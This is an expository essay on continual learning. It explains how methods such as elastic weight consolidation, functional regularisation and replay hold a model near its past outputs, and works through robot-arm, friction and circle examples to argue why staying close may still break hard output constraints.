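# Why staying close to past outputs may not keep a continually trained model within its valid range

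## How continual learning methods hold a model near its past behaviour

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, or on a changing stream of data, without losing what it learned earlier. For example, a robot arm might have to learn new motions over months while keeping its hand on the surface of a sphere, perhaps to avoid hitting something. The sphere example comes from *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025). The usual methods keep the arm's old motions close to what they were. But a hand that stays close to its old path may still leave the sphere, which raises the question of what would keep it there.

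An output is valid here if it satisfies the constraint, even when it is a poor answer. For example, a hand on the sphere is valid even though it is at the wrong point, but a hand two millimetres above the right point is not. The valid set for a given input contains all of its valid outputs.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. For the arm, the input might be the name of a motion and the time since it began, and the output might be three coordinates for the hand. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. Each small training step shifts the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss. A task is a set of examples together with its loss, such as one motion with its demonstrations or one group of image categories with labelled photographs.

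The same parameters serve every task. Once training moves to a second task, each step lowers the loss on that task without taking the first into account. This causes catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers guessed in 1986 that the many small parameter changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. Three years later, McCloskey and Cohen trained simple networks on one set of data after another and found that they don't. The same network can learn both tasks when training mixes their examples, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting.

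So mixing everything together would do, if all the old data were still on hand and computing were free. In industry this is roughly what happens: companies periodically retrain from scratch on all their data. Continual learning is for the cases where that costs too much or the old data are gone. Most of its standard methods add a second term to the loss of the new task, here task $B$:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \lambda \cdot (\text{departure from the past})$$

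The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the past gets. The model forgets if $\lambda$ is too low and cannot learn task $B$ if it is too high. The methods differ in how they measure the departure from past behaviour, and on which inputs.

### Distance between parameters

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced. Its loss is

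$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\, F_i\, d_i^2, \qquad d_i = \theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}$$

where $\theta^*_A$ stands for the parameters at the end of task $A$, $d_i$ is how far the $i$-th parameter has moved since then, and $F_i$ is the weight on that move. One can picture a spring that ties each parameter to its old value, with stiff springs on the parameters that matter for task $A$ and slack ones on the rest.

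The penalty weights $F_i$ come from a probabilistic argument. A probability distribution over the parameters captures all the information about them in task $A$'s data, but it is too complicated to store. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centred on $\theta^*_A$, with a separate width for each parameter. The negative logarithm of this curve gives the quadratic penalty. The widths come from the diagonal entries $F_i$ of the Fisher information matrix, which near a minimum equal the second derivatives of the loss. $F_i$ is therefore large where the loss on task $A$ rises steeply as $\theta_i$ moves. EWC controls a weighted distance in parameter space and uses task $A$'s inputs only once, to compute $F$.

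A good solution for task $B$ is likely to lie near $\theta^*_A$ because large networks have many parameter settings that perform equally well. This is a plausibility argument, and it concerns low error on task $A$, which for the arm is different from staying on the sphere.

In one test of EWC, each task was to recognise MNIST handwritten digits after a fixed random shuffle of the pixels. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier shuffles. Penalising changes to every parameter equally protected the first task but prevented the network from learning the second. With EWC, the network learned a long series of shuffles with only a modest increase in error. In another test, a single network trained on ten Atari games in turn, with each game's score capped at 1, the human level. Without EWC, the total score never reached 1 because the network never retained more than one game. With EWC,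 it learned several.

Memory Aware Synapses keeps the quadratic penalty and changes the weights. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, look at how strongly the output reacts to each parameter, and leave the loss out of it:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left\lVert \frac{\partial F(x_k;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i} \right\rVert$$

Here $F(x_k;\theta)$ is the network's output on the input $x_k$ (not a Fisher weight), and $\Omega_i$ replaces $F_i$ in the penalty. For speed, the practical version measures the sensitivity of the squared length of the output vector, which takes one pass through the network instead of one per output. The formula uses no labels, so the inputs can be any that the model receives in use. Aljundi and colleagues state that the method therefore preserves the function where those inputs are dense and leaves it free to change elsewhere.

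Both methods use parameter distance as a stand-in for change in behaviour, which is what matters. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, tracked how far an image classifier's parameters and outputs each moved during training. The ratio between the two distances changed throughout. For most of the run, larger parameter changes between successive passes through the data tended to go with smaller changes in output. The study measured plain parameter distance, without EWC's weights, so the result is evidence about parameter distance in general more than a direct test of EWC.

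### Distance between outputs

An alternative is functional regularisation, which penalises changes in the outputs themselves. It needs a way to measure the distance between two outputs, and a set of inputs on which to compare the old and new models. Van de Ven and colleagues call these inputs anchor points.

For outputs that are plain numbers, like the coordinates of a hand, the natural choice is the $L^2$ distance, whose square is

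$$\lVert f_\theta - f_{\theta_A}\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_A}(x)|^2\,\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |f_\theta(x_i) - f_{\theta_A}(x_i)|^2$$

This distance is the average squared difference between the two models' outputs on the same inputs. For the arm, it is the mean squared gap between where the hand used to go and where it goes now. Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples are enough to estimate the distance to within a few percent. They then stored 1,024 old examples along with the network's outputs on them, and penalised the distance while the network learned eight shuffled-digit tasks. This protected the first task better than EWC did. It also beat ordinary retraining on the same stored examples, possibly because retraining overfits such a small set. It did not beat Synaptic Intelligence, a parameter penalty whose importance weights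 accumulate during training.

*Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference* (Rudner, Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives similarly mixed comparisons. On a sequence of digit tasks, it lists its own output-based method at 99.5% accuracy. EWC and Synaptic Intelligence both penalise changes to the weights, but EWC is listed at 63.1% and Synaptic Intelligence at 98.9%.

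Where the output is a set of probabilities, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an old distribution $p$ and a new one $q$ over the same options it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and grows as $q$ takes probability away from options that $p$ favoured. Suppose a classifier used to give "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%. A drift to 80% and 20% gives a divergence of about 0.04, while a drift to 40% and 60%, which flips the answer, gives about 0.55. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the value, and papers differ on which model comes first. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025), for example, puts the new model first.

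Training a model to match another's probabilities goes by the name of distillation. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, brought it into continual learning with a neat trick for doing without old data. Before training on a new task, they run the old network on the new task's images and record its probabilities for the old categories. During training, the network has to fit the new labels and also keep reproducing those recorded probabilities, through the loss

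$$L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_j y'_j \log \hat{y}'_j$$

with $y'$ the recorded probabilities and $\hat{y}'$ the current ones. This differs from the KL divergence only by a quantity that does not depend on $\theta$, so minimising one minimises the other. The primes mark a softening step: raise each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescale. With $T = 2$, the value Li and Hoiem settled on, 90 and 10 become 75 and 25, which gives the unlikely options more influence.

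Li and Hoiem replaced distillation with other reasonable losses, got very similar results, and concluded that "the similarity measure is not crucial." Their experiments were on image classification, so the conclusion may not hold for a hand on a sphere.

They do acknowledge that the choice of inputs is a weakness. New images may represent the old ones poorly, and van de Ven and colleagues add that nothing guarantees current inputs are suitable anchor points for past tasks. An arm that practises only on the upper half of its sphere would incur no penalty for changes in the lower half.

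Language models can get around this because they can generate text that resembles their own training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on prior data, and penalise the KL divergence between old and new predictions on text that the model itself produced. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, the penalty almost entirely removed the accompanying drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary training on substitute pretraining text, without reference to the old model's predictions, caused more forgetting than using no protection. The method is limited by the model's capacity, because a small model that has already trained on an enormous amount of text cannot learn new material without forgetting something.

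### Replay

Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the new training. In the notation of Gupta and colleagues the loss is a weighted sum,

$$L(\theta) = \alpha\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{buffer}}(\theta)$$

where the buffer holds the old examples and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Strictly speaking this controls no distance from the old model. It controls the error on the buffer's inputs, measured against their original labels, and the network may move as far as it likes provided that error stays low. In practice the line is blurry. If the targets for the replayed inputs come from the old model's predictions instead of from stored labels, replay turns into functional regularisation, and many methods combine the two.

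Replay is also the most popular strategy, according to Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*. For large language models, *MSSR* (2026) presents replay as more practical because it only changes the data, while an EWC-style penalty needs reliable importance estimates for billions of parameters and distillation adds to training and storage requirements. In robotics, *RIFAR* (2026) describes several replay schemes from 2026, including one that divides the storage space among the phases of a manipulation.

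*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how the field is expanding beyond these methods. Some systems keep new knowledge in external memories and skill libraries instead of in parameters. Others use on-policy training, in which the model learns from outputs it has just generated. Models trained this way tend to forget less, which the survey explains by noting that the older kind of update pulls the model further from its initial behaviour.

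### No term for the valid set

None of these formulas has a term that measures how far a new output is from the sphere, although the old outputs and examples in some of them may well lie on it. EWC contains old parameters and the curvature of an old loss, and Memory Aware Synapses contains old parameters and sensitivities. The $L^2$ and KL penalties contain old outputs, and replay contains old examples with their labels.

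The omission matters even in a simple case. If the hand is at the top of a sphere one metre in radius and drifts one centimetre, the $L^2$ penalty is the same whether it moves sideways or straight up. But the sideways drift leaves the hand about a twentieth of a millimetre off the surface, while the upward drift leaves it a centimetre off.

The practical version of Memory Aware Synapses comes closest to containing the constraint, but only by coincidence. It weights parameters by their effect on the squared length of the output vector, and that length is the hand's distance from the origin of the coordinates. The constraint keeps this distance fixed if the origin is the centre of the sphere, but not if it is the robot's base.

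Continual learning methods are designed to preserve performance, so it is not a mistake that they hold a model near its past behaviour. Rudner and colleagues write that for a network to keep its abilities, its predictions on data from past tasks "must not change significantly". This rule limits how much the predictions change, regardless of the direction.

### Why the standard tests rarely show a problem

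Image classification almost completely hides the gap between staying close to past outputs and staying within the valid range. A classifier's last step turns its raw scores into probabilities that are positive and add up to one, and the prediction is the category with the highest probability. However the parameters change, short of a numerical breakdown, the output is a category from the list. If the only requirement is that the answer be a listed category, every output the network can produce is valid, even when it is badly wrong.

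Researchers test continual learning methods mostly on image classification, which Inamdar and colleagues describe as still the primary domain for continual learning studies. LibContinual, a software library that Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built for fair comparison, implements 19 methods from five families. The datasets it lists are all collections of images to classify, and its two main measures are both averages of accuracy. The usual forgetting score is also based on accuracy. It is the model's accuracy on a task just after learning it, minus its accuracy on the same task later.

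Inamdar and colleagues argue that this score is too harsh. In their experiments, networks that seemed to have lost a task regained most of their accuracy after seeing five examples of it, even with plain training and no protection against forgetting. Such quick recovery is useful for a classifier, but a robot arm that has to stay on a surface may collide with it before receiving five corrective examples.

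Robots have real constraints, but the robot experiments in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) do not measure whether a model respects them. The paper reports results on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, for large pretrained models that turn camera images and written instructions into actions. On one group of tasks, a model called Pi0 lost on average about 70 percentage points of success on earlier tasks after plain sequential training and 61 with EWC, but lost nothing with replay of a fifth of the old data. A second model, GR00T, showed the same pattern, except that EWC did not help. Success in these experiments is a yes-or-no test on the state of the scene, and the forgetting score is the drop in the success rate. An arm that swings through a forbidden region and still puts the object in the right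 place therefore scores the same as one that goes round it.

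## What makes an output valid, and how much change it can absorb

Write $V(x)$ for the valid set of an input $x$. In robotics, a few equations and inequalities often describe it. *RMRRT* (2026), a paper on planning robot movements, combines them in one definition:

$$\mathcal{F} = \{\, q : g(q) = 0,\ \ h_i(q) > 0 \text{ for every } i \,\}$$

Here $q$ is the robot's configuration, such as its joint angles. For the arm on the sphere, the equality could keep the hand on the surface while the inequalities keep the elbow clear of the table.

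Some valid sets are the same for every input. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) gives the fixed limits of a robot's actuators as an example and contrasts them with sets that change with the input. For instance, the accelerations that are safe for an aircraft depend on how close it is to an obstacle.

### Validity and accuracy

*An Analysis under a Unified Formulation of Learning Algorithms with Output Constraints* (Song and Lee, 2024) treats accuracy and validity as separate tasks. The main task is to predict as accurately as possible, and the subtask is only to produce an output that satisfies the constraints.

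A grasping problem from Oh, Min and colleagues (2026), in *SOC-Net*, shows how far apart the two can be. An object rests on four contacts, and a network has to choose the force at each one so that together they produce a required push and twist. A contact slips if the sideways force on it is too large for the upward force, so each contact has to satisfy

$$\sqrt{f_x^2 + f_y^2} \le \mu f_z$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. Setting all the forces to zero satisfies this perfectly and drops the object. That output is valid but wrong. Now take forces that produce almost exactly the required push, with one contact a hundredth of a newton over its limit. They are nearly right, and invalid.

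Oh and colleagues trained one network on this problem without the friction limits and two with them. The unconstrained network was the most accurate, with roughly a quarter of the others' squared error, but it broke a friction limit on 31% of the 4,096 test inputs, by as much as half a newton. Of the other two, the network trained with a penalty on violations broke a limit on 0.19% of inputs, and the one with a built-in correction broke none. Accuracy and staying within the limits don't conflict here, because conventional optimisation software found forces with practically no error and no violations. However, it took about two seconds for the whole test set, while the networks took less than a fifth of a millisecond.

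### Labels that win by a margin

Suppose an app identifies mushrooms from photographs and must never name an edible species when shown a poisonous one. The network gives each species a score, and the app displays the species with the highest score. For a photograph of a death cap, a list of scores is a valid output if a poisonous species has the highest score. If that species leads by a wide margin, all the scores can change slightly in any direction and the output will still be valid.

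The amount of room depends on the margin $m$, the lead of the top score over the runner-up. If every score moves by less than $m/2$, the winning label stays the same. To see why, let $s_a$ be the top score and $s_b$ any other, so that $s_a - s_b \ge m$. After the change, the new scores satisfy $s'_a > s_a - m/2$ and $s'_b < s_b + m/2$. Subtracting gives

$$s'_a - s'_b > (s_a - s_b) - m \ge 0$$

so $a$ still beats every rival. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FragileFlow*, prove this for changes to the input, such as typing errors in a question. The argument involves only the scores, so it applies just as well when the change comes from further training.

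With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the margin is 2, and the label is safe as long as every score moves by less than 1, which is half the margin. This limit can't be raised in general, because a leader that falls by 1 and a runner-up that rises by 1 end in a tie. But many larger changes are harmless, such as adding 10 to every score, which doesn't change their order. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states the exact condition, which is that the label changes only if some rival gains more on the leader than the gap between them. The paper concerns language models run at different levels of numerical precision, and it estimates the typical shift in a score at about 0.026, which is only enough to overturn a near tie.

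Other changes to a model are much larger. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that adapt while in use. One adaptation recalculates the network's internal averages from the incoming images and combines the predictions for each image and its mirror image. When the images arrived grouped by class, this adaptation lowered accuracy from 51% to 23%, so at least 28% of the images must have received a different label. For each of those images, some score must have moved by at least half the margin.

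### Surfaces with no thickness

An equality constraint leaves no such room. Suppose an output $y$ has to have length 1, which puts it on a sphere of radius 1. Move it outwards by a small amount $a$ and sideways by a small amount $b$. Its new length is

$$\sqrt{(1+a)^2 + b^2} \approx 1 + a + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2$$

so the violation is about $|a + b^2/2|$. Because $b$ enters only as a square, the sideways centimetre in the earlier example did little harm. To stay exactly on the sphere, however, the output has to move inwards by almost exactly $b^2/2$ to compensate, and an ordinary prediction error will practically never have that proportion.

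*Induced Riemannian Metrics for Motion Planning with Constraints* (Kyaw, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for motion planners, which search for a path by trying many configurations. A robot may have to hold a tool level, keep its hand on a surface, or use two arms to carry one object. The configurations that satisfy such a constraint form a manifold, a smooth curved set with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The manifold has no volume in that space, so a configuration picked at random almost surely violates the constraint. Some planners avoid this problem by taking a small step tangent to the manifold and then correcting the result back onto it.

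In practice there has to be some tolerance, if only because computers round numbers. Oh and colleagues counted a friction violation only above a millionth of a newton. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for enforcing nonlinear equations that is guaranteed, under certain conditions, to meet any chosen tolerance, but not to reach zero error. A tolerance of $\tau$ turns the sphere into a shell of thickness $2\tau$. Outputs in the middle of the shell then have only $\tau$ of room on either side.

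### Limits that the best output touches

An inequality such as a force limit defines a region with an inside, but the best output often lies on the edge, where it lacks the margin that the mushroom labels had. Suppose a task would go best with a force of 12 newtons, but the limit is 10. If the loss rises steadily on both sides of 12, the best permitted force is exactly 10. The output stays valid if it drifts down by 0.1 newtons but becomes invalid if it drifts up by the same amount. If the drift is equally likely to go either way, half of the outputs become violations, no matter how small the drift is.

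This situation arises whenever a constraint stops a model from doing what would otherwise be best. In a second experiment, Oh and colleagues simulated an aircraft that had to reach a goal behind a spherical obstacle. The constraint on its commanded acceleration was strict enough to keep it out of the obstacle even if the actuators were somewhat inaccurate. A network trained without the constraint achieved an objective value of 127, where lower is better, against 168 for the corrected network, but violated the constraint in every flight. Since meeting the constraint worsened the objective this much, the best valid flights probably reach the constraint's limit for at least part of the way.

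Training a model to aim slightly inside its limits leaves a margin for error. *DeepOPF+* (2020) did this for electricity grids, training a network to predict the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading any line. The cheapest settings can load a line right up to its limit, so a small prediction error can overload it. Training with slightly tightened limits raised the share of predictions that satisfied the real ones by as much as 38 percentage points, from 62% to 100%. The resulting costs differed from the optimal ones by at most 1.94%. The same method would leave some room for drift in continual learning, as long as the drift is smaller than the margin. It doesn't work when valid outputs must lie on the surface of a sphere, because moving off the surface in either direction makes them invalid.

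### Violation is at most the drift

Staying close to past outputs does provide some protection. Let $y_{\text{old}}$ be the old model's output on an input $x$, and $y$ the new model's output on the same input. If $y_{\text{old}}$ was valid, then

$$\min_{v \in V(x)} |y - v| \ \le\ |y - y_{\text{old}}|$$

The left side is the violation, the distance from $y$ to the nearest valid output, and the right side is the drift. The inequality holds because $y_{\text{old}}$ is itself valid, so the nearest valid output can't be further from $y$ than $y_{\text{old}}$ is. If the old output already had a violation of $e$, the new violation is at most $e$ plus the drift.

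This holds for valid sets of any shape, so a hand that stays within 1 cm of an old path on the sphere also stays within 1 cm of the sphere. It may be much closer, as when it drifts sideways.

Whether staying close to past outputs is enough depends on the tolerance. If the nearest obstacle is 2 cm off the surface, a functional penalty keeps the hand safe by limiting its drift to 1 cm. If the obstacle is 5 mm away, the same limit doesn't rule out a collision. We also need to know the drift on the specific input, which can't be inferred from an average over many inputs.

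For some constraints, the size of a violation hardly matters. Song and Lee distinguish training signals that record only whether an output breaks a constraint from signals that record by how much. The bound concerns the size of the violation, but a contact just past its friction limit already slips. Outputs built from discrete parts, such as program text, are a more extreme case, since one missing bracket can invalidate the whole program.

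### Motions that have to reach a goal

Another kind of constraint applies to a whole motion at once. Robots often learn a rule $\dot{x} = f(x)$ that gives the hand's velocity $\dot{x}$ at each position $x$. The hand must reach its goal if it keeps following the rule, so no single velocity is valid or invalid by itself.

Suppose a hand has to slide 2 metres along a rail, slowing to 1 cm per second at the halfway mark to pass something delicate. Later training shifts every velocity 2 cm per second backwards. The hand still moves forwards at a good speed at the start, but its velocity at the halfway mark would now be 1 cm per second backwards. If the velocity varies smoothly along the rail, it must be zero somewhere before that mark, and the hand stops there, more than a metre from its goal.

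This is consistent with the bound, because if the output is the whole path, it has also drifted by more than a metre. But a penalty on the velocities would measure only the 2 cm per second.

*An Energy-based Approach to Ensure the Stability of Learned Dynamical Systems* (2020) lists three ways such a rule can fail: the motion may settle at a false goal, loop forever, or diverge. Ordinary regression offers no inherent protection against these failures, as *Learning Dynamical Systems Encoding Non-Linearity within Space Curvature* (2024) points out. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs control problems in which the error of simple learned policies, relative to the best achievable error on the expert's own states, grows exponentially with the length of the motion, even though the expert and the physical system are both stable.

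Still, some motions can absorb a lot of change. Take the rule $\dot{x} = -x$, under which the hand heads straight for a goal at $x = 0$, with a speed in metres per second equal to its distance in metres. Add any change $e(x)$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. The quantity $\tfrac{1}{2}|x|^2$ then changes at the rate

$$x \cdot (-x + e(x)) \ \le\ -|x|\,(|x| - \varepsilon)$$

which is negative as long as the hand is more than $\varepsilon$ from the goal. It therefore keeps approaching until it is within about $\varepsilon$. The same 2 cm per second that stranded the hand on the rail costs this one at most about 2 cm. The difference is that this hand moves slowly only when it is near its goal.

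A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling along every path until the motion reaches an equilibrium, and it is the standard tool for proving convergence. *Multi-CONDOR* (Di Marzo, Ramírez Montero and colleagues, 2026) uses one for motions with several permitted goals, such as grasping a container by either of two handles. A path halfway between two good ones might reach neither handle. The paper's network translates the robot's position into an internal space where a simple reference motion is known to converge. If the translated motion matches the reference at every position, every path leads to a goal or to an unstable equilibrium, from which the slightest disturbance would dislodge the robot.

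Training encourages this match but does not guarantee it, so Di Marzo and colleagues also tested the trained models. They simulated motions from a 16 by 16 grid of starting positions and measured the share that ended more than about 1% of the workspace's width from every goal. For StableNODE, an earlier method that also uses a Lyapunov function, the share was 0.31% on tasks with two goals and 7.29% on tasks with three, while for their own method it was zero. This is good evidence that the tested models' motions end near a goal, but the grid does not include every starting position, and the models would need to be tested again after further training.

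### Which distance to measure

The rail example went wrong because the penalty measured velocity while the constraint measured position. The penalty and constraint can also measure different quantities for a single pose of a robot arm.

In a simple example, an arm moves in a plane and has two links, each 1 metre long. Later training adds 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree, to the shoulder angle and leaves the elbow angle unchanged. The hand swings around the shoulder, so it travels 0.01 times its distance from the shoulder. When the arm is straight, that distance is 2 metres and the hand moves 2 cm. When the elbow is bent by 120 degrees from straight, the shoulder, elbow and hand form an equilateral triangle, so the distance is 1 metre and the hand moves 1 cm.

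If the hand has to stay within 1.5 cm of its old position, the bent arm meets this limit and the straight arm doesn't, even though a penalty on the joint angles is the same for both.

The direction of the drift matters too. Let the shoulder angle change by $\Delta_1$ and the elbow angle by $\Delta_2$, with the elbow bent by $\phi$ from straight. For small changes, the hand moves by a distance whose square is

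$$|\Delta_{\text{hand}}|^2 \approx (2 + 2\cos\phi)\,\Delta_1^2 + 2(1 + \cos\phi)\,\Delta_1 \Delta_2 + \Delta_2^2$$

whereas an ordinary penalty on the joint angles is proportional to $\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2$. For a straight arm, the formula reduces to $(2\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)^2$. Turning the shoulder by 0.01 radians one way and the elbow by 0.02 the other way therefore leaves the hand almost where it was, even though the joints have moved more than before. Northwestern University's *5.4. Manipulability*, a lesson on robot kinematics, illustrates this with an ellipse: equal joint velocities in all directions become hand velocities that are larger in some directions than in others, and the shape of the ellipse depends on the arm's pose.

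One way to deal with the mismatch is to keep measuring joint angles and allow for the worst pose. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (2026) shows that a small error in one joint moves the hand by at most that error times the total length of the links beyond the joint. For the shoulder, this length is 2 metres, so if only the shoulder drifts, keeping the drift below 0.0075 radians keeps the hand within the 1.5 cm tolerance in every pose. However, this limit is twice as strict as it needs to be when the elbow is bent by 120 degrees.

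The other way is to change what the penalty measures. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a model of the arm's geometry to convert joint angles into the hand's position and orientation, and measuring drift there. A designer can also have the network output hand movements directly. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) describes both options as common, and notes that when a network outputs changes in joint angles, the resulting hand movement also depends on the current pose.

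Hand position isn't always the right choice, however. The bent arm can reach the same point with its elbow on the opposite side, 1.7 metres from where it was. A penalty on hand position would then be zero, even though the elbow might be inside a wall. If the elbow has to avoid a wall, the penalty has to include the elbow's position.

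## The argument from small changes to valid outputs, premise by premise

In the sphere example, Mitchell and colleagues imagine a robot that has learned a motion from demonstrations, and every point of the motion lies on the sphere. They ask what happens if EWC protects this motion while the robot learns others. EWC assumes that the loss on an old task rises roughly in proportion to its penalty, so keeping the penalty small should keep the old loss low.

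But even if the predictions at the old parameters all lie on the sphere, Mitchell and colleagues think that predictions at other parameters that are only close to the old predictions probably will not. That is unacceptable if the sphere is there to prevent collisions. They make the same criticism of continual learning methods in general, which they say "assume that sufficiently close outputs will remain valid".

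This is a conceptual argument in a position paper. Mitchell and colleagues trained no arm and measured no violations, so the word "likely" rests on geometry alone: a surface has no thickness, and almost any small change leaves it. How far the hand would leave it depends on how much drift the methods really allow. For parameter penalties, the reasoning from small changes to valid outputs needs four claims:

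- A penalty on drift keeps the drift small.
- A small weighted drift in the parameters means a small change in the outputs.
- A small change to a valid output leaves it valid.
- Many small updates add up to a small one.

Functional regularisation can skip the step from parameters to outputs, but it still needs the other three claims.

### How firmly a penalty holds

The best evidence for penalties is that they reduce forgetting. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, split CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, into five tasks of two categories each. After training on the five tasks in turn, a network without a penalty averaged 69.5% accuracy and one with the EWC penalty averaged 84.9%. On handwritten digits, EWC raised the average from 85.4% to 99.1%.

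Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain how this works by rearranging a single training step. For one parameter $\theta$ with old value $\theta^*$ and importance $F$, the step is

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-c)\,\theta + c\,\theta^* - \eta\, g, \qquad c = \eta\lambda F$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the slope of the new task's loss. Each step mixes the current value with the old one and then moves the result in the direction that suits the new task. Over many steps, this works like a lower learning rate for the important parameters.

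The formula also shows what a penalty can't do. The parameter comes to rest when the pull towards its old value balances the push from the new task, which happens at

$$|\theta - \theta^*| = \frac{|g|}{\lambda F}$$

So the penalty does not set a fixed limit on the drift. If the new task's gradient is twice as large at the point where the penalty balances it, the drift is also twice as large. The penalty barely restricts a parameter whose importance is near zero.

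Raising $\lambda$ reduces the drift only while the steps stay small enough. Once $c$ exceeds 1, the mixing overshoots the old value, which Lubana and colleagues found often makes training unstable. If $c$ exceeds 2, each overshoot is larger than the one before.

### From parameters to outputs

EWC weights each parameter by its entry in the Fisher information matrix, and there is a good reason for that choice. As van de Ven puts it, these entries measure how much the network's output would change if each parameter changed slightly. For a small drift $d$, a standard approximation makes this precise:

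$$\text{average } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new}) \ \approx\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\, d_i^2$$

The formula averages over the old task's inputs and, like EWC, ignores interactions between parameters. Within those limits, EWC is a form of functional regularisation that needs little compute and no stored inputs.

However, the approximation is accurate only near the old parameters, because EWC computes $F$ once, at the end of the old task. A strong new task can push the parameters so far that the old sensitivities no longer apply.

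Many implementations also don't compute the true Fisher information, which averages over the labels the model would predict. A common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses only the correct label for each example, and two popular software libraries also square the average slope of a whole batch instead of each example's slope. In van de Ven's CIFAR-10 test, the exact calculation gave 84.9% accuracy, the empirical Fisher 83.3% and the batch version 83.4%. On the digits, all three did equally well at their best settings, but the batch version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. A value of $\lambda$ copied from another paper may therefore give much weaker protection than it did in that paper.

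A more specific flaw of the empirical Fisher is that it gives little weight to old examples the network gets right with high confidence. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, shows that it weights each old example in proportion to the squared slope of the loss with respect to the network's output. For a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, this weight shrinks like $\varepsilon^2$. An example that the network gets right with 99.9% confidence therefore receives about one ten-thousandth the weight of one it gets right with 90% confidence.

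If the robot arm is trained by minimising the squared distance between the hand and its target, the slope is zero wherever the hand is exactly on target. The empirical Fisher would therefore give no protection to the points that the network has learned perfectly and that lie exactly on the sphere. The exact Fisher information doesn't have this problem.

Wiest's remedy is to divide out the size of the slope, which raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, an image classification benchmark, by 2.00 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). The framework behind the remedy is more useful for constraints. It derives a penalty from a quantity that later training should preserve. This quantity can be any differentiable number computed from the model's output on an old input. Choosing the old loss gives EWC with the empirical Fisher.

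A designer could instead protect the hand's distance from the centre of the sphere. The penalty would then apply to parameter changes that move the hand in or out, but not to those that move it sideways. This would answer the objection that EWC protects the old loss and not the constraint. But a strong new loss could still outweigh the penalty, and the penalty would miss the slight increase in distance caused by a long sideways move. Wiest's experiments protect the old loss, so they don't show how well this version would work.

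Even a good measure of sensitivity can protect the wrong parameters. Lubana and colleagues found that the usual importance scores are lower in a network's deeper layers, where most forgetting arises, according to earlier work they cite. When they rescaled the scores so that every layer had the same average importance, the networks forgot less. Giving parameters equal or random importance also worked better than using the usual scores.

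### Two targets on a circle

If the penalty works as intended and the outputs hardly change, the violation is also small, because it can't exceed the drift. A classifier with a good margin has no violation. But an output that must lie on a curve can still become invalid, as a small example shows.

The output $y$ is a point in the plane and must lie on a circle of radius 1. For a certain input, the old target was $(1,0)$ and the new one is $(0,1)$, both on the circle. The new task's loss is the squared distance to the new target, and a functional penalty with weight $k$ holds the output near the old one:

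$$|y-(0,1)|^2 + k\,|y-(1,0)|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best output and its length:

$$y = \frac{(k,\,1)}{1+k}, \qquad |y| = \frac{\sqrt{k^2+1}}{1+k}$$

| Penalty weight $k$ | Output | Length | Violation | Drift from old target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 9 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 99 | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

All of these outputs lie on the line segment between the two targets, which meets the circle only at its endpoints, so no finite positive $k$ gives a valid point. With $k=0$, the output is the new target and the model forgets the old one. As $k$ grows without limit, the output approaches the old target and the model learns nothing.

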